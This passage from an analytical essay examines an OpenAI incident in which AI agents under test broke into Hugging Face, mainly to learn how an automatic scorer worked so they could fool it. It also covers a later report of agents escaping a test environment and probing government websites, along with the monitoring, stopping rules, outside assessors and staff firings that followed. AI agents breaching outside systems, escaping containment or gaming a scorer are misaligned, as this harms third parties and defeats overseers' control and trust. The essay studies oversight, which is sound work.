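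OpenAI first said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. Despite the limits on the investigation, METR found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Hiding the answer key better would not have removed their main reason for breaking in.

OpenAI also became more forthcoming as the work went on. The work was originally planned for two days, but when METR's team pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much fuller set of transcripts. METR praised OpenAI's openness and called the exercise an excellent precedent.

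For the study of organizations, the main limitation is METR's scope. METR can tell the public a great deal about why agents joined the attack, but its remit did not include why OpenAI's staff let the run continue in June. The main public evidence on that question is OpenAI's own account.

According to The Decoder, METR says a thorough inquiry would need the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data for similar behavior. In July and August METR had most of the relevant transcripts and spoke with nine researchers at some length. It had neither the main model nor the training data.

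OpenAI has since moved toward a standing arrangement. In November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. The published terms cover the choice of questions, disputes, conversations with employees and the right to publish. This answers part of the criticism, since the assessors no longer have to agree on terms during a crisis. The arrangement is a pilot, and its value will depend on whether an assessor can publish a finding that OpenAI dislikes.

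### The October firings

At the start of October, news broke that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak had also been METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager.

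OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken company policy. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose the details or connect the firings to METR or the incident.

The three gave a different account in a joint letter. They denied leaking to a news site any concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor Astra, and denied acting improperly in their dealings with METR. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, orally but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT staff to remove it when she no longer needed it.

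The public evidence is not enough to determine who is right. A company that has just lost control of its own agents has good reason to enforce its rules on sensitive information, but it would also find it convenient to lose the employees who knew most about what had gone wrong. The three former employees have an interest in defending their reputations, as OpenAI does in defending its decision.

Some of the consequences are the same either way. The letter says the firings have made other employees afraid to speak up. If that is true, an engineer who sees something odd next May might be less likely to mention it, and clearer escalation rules will not help if nobody uses them. Within three months of the incident, OpenAI had also lost two people who helped reconstruct it.

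The letter expressed concern that OpenAI might use the firings to end its work with METR or limit METR's access. OpenAI did continue working with METR, which was among the assessors it announced in November.

Two other reported changes in OpenAI's safety staff are poor evidence of how the company responded to the incident. News outlets reported an earlier safety chief's exit before the incident became public, so the incident did not cause that exit. A report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic risks, is disputed.

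### The limits of learning by accident

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot," and much of its response fixes what failed. It has isolated the tests more strictly, monitored them more closely and trained its models to stop when a task is impossible. This is learning by trial and error, which works well when errors are survivable and similar ones recur.

Neither condition is certain here. The agents took credentials and limited internal data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. A break-in at a hospital could have done far more harm before anyone learned from it. OpenAI says future incidents may not resemble this one. Its models are changing quickly, so a safeguard that works now may fail against next year's agents.

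The best defense of OpenAI's approach is that it does not rely entirely on lessons from this accident. Wider monitoring and clear authority to stop a run should help against many kinds of misbehavior, as should the company's plan to use its own models to search for weaknesses before an agent finds them. Planned tests can reveal problems with much less harm than an accident, but they will tend to find the kinds of problem their designers can imagine, and in July the designers had not imagined a message board.

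### Anthropic and Meta

Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release.

These disclosures make it less likely that the incident was due solely to problems at OpenAI. If three developers lost control of tests, part of the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as testing models with reduced safeguards in environments that the models can escape. The missed warnings of May and June can still be attributed only to OpenAI, because the public record does not show whether staff at Anthropic or Meta saw similar signs and did not act on them.

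The companies reached different conclusions about pausing. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic saw no need to pause its training. That judgment could be sound if Anthropic's monitors already covered the kind of test that went wrong at OpenAI. It could also mean that Anthropic, like the American coal mines, learned less from an accident that happened to another company.

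When a company admits that its model has hacked a real system, other developers can look for the same problem. To show that it has also learned from the event, the company would need to give details like those OpenAI gave in August: which alarms its staff received, what they decided, and who can now stop a test.

### Applying the three checks

All of OpenAI's changes are less than five months old. The table applies the three checks for lasting change to them as they stood in early December 2026.

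| Change | Still in force? | Staff and authority? | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week training pause | Ended, as planned | Not applicable | Gave time for repairs |
| Wider monitoring | Still part of the November safeguards | About 20 percent extra computing power; pages staff at any hour | Cannot yet be answered |
| Escalation rules and 30-minute rule | Announced in August; framework then still in development | Paged staff can end a run | Cannot yet be answered |
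| Fast and automatic stopping | Since November | Can halt research work across the company | Cannot yet be answered |
| Outside assessors | Pilot since November | Four organizations; written terms for disputes and publication | Cannot yet be answered |

OpenAI seems to do better on the second check than NASA's safety office did after Challenger, because the responders it pages can end a run themselves. But the company says it "expects" them to pause a run, and much could depend on how managers treat the first employee who stops an important run because of a false alarm.

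A comparable event may already have happened. In late September, Ruiz's newsletter *Did OpenAI lose control?* reported that OpenAI had paused training a second time after agents escaped a test environment and probed government websites. If this is accurate, the stronger isolation failed within about two months, though the company did stop training once it knew. The newsletter gives only a brief summary, which is weak evidence for such a serious claim. Judging the reforms would also require knowing how quickly an alarm went off and whether staff paused the run within 30 minutes.

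If the report is wrong and nothing comparable has happened since August, that is only slightly reassuring. Suppose that such incidents would happen once a year on average without effective reforms, and that effective reforms would prevent three-quarters of them. The probability of four months without an incident would be about 72 percent if the reforms were useless and 92 percent if they worked. Someone who initially gave the reforms a 50 percent chance of working should now raise that to about 56 percent.

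OpenAI can find out more without waiting for another incident. Its technical report describes automatic probes that will regularly check whether its controls are working, much like GitLab's daily tests of its backups. These probes can show that an alarm goes off, but not whether a tired employee will respond by stopping an expensive run in the middle of the night. To learn that, the company would have to stage realistic alarms without warning and count how often employees stop the run.
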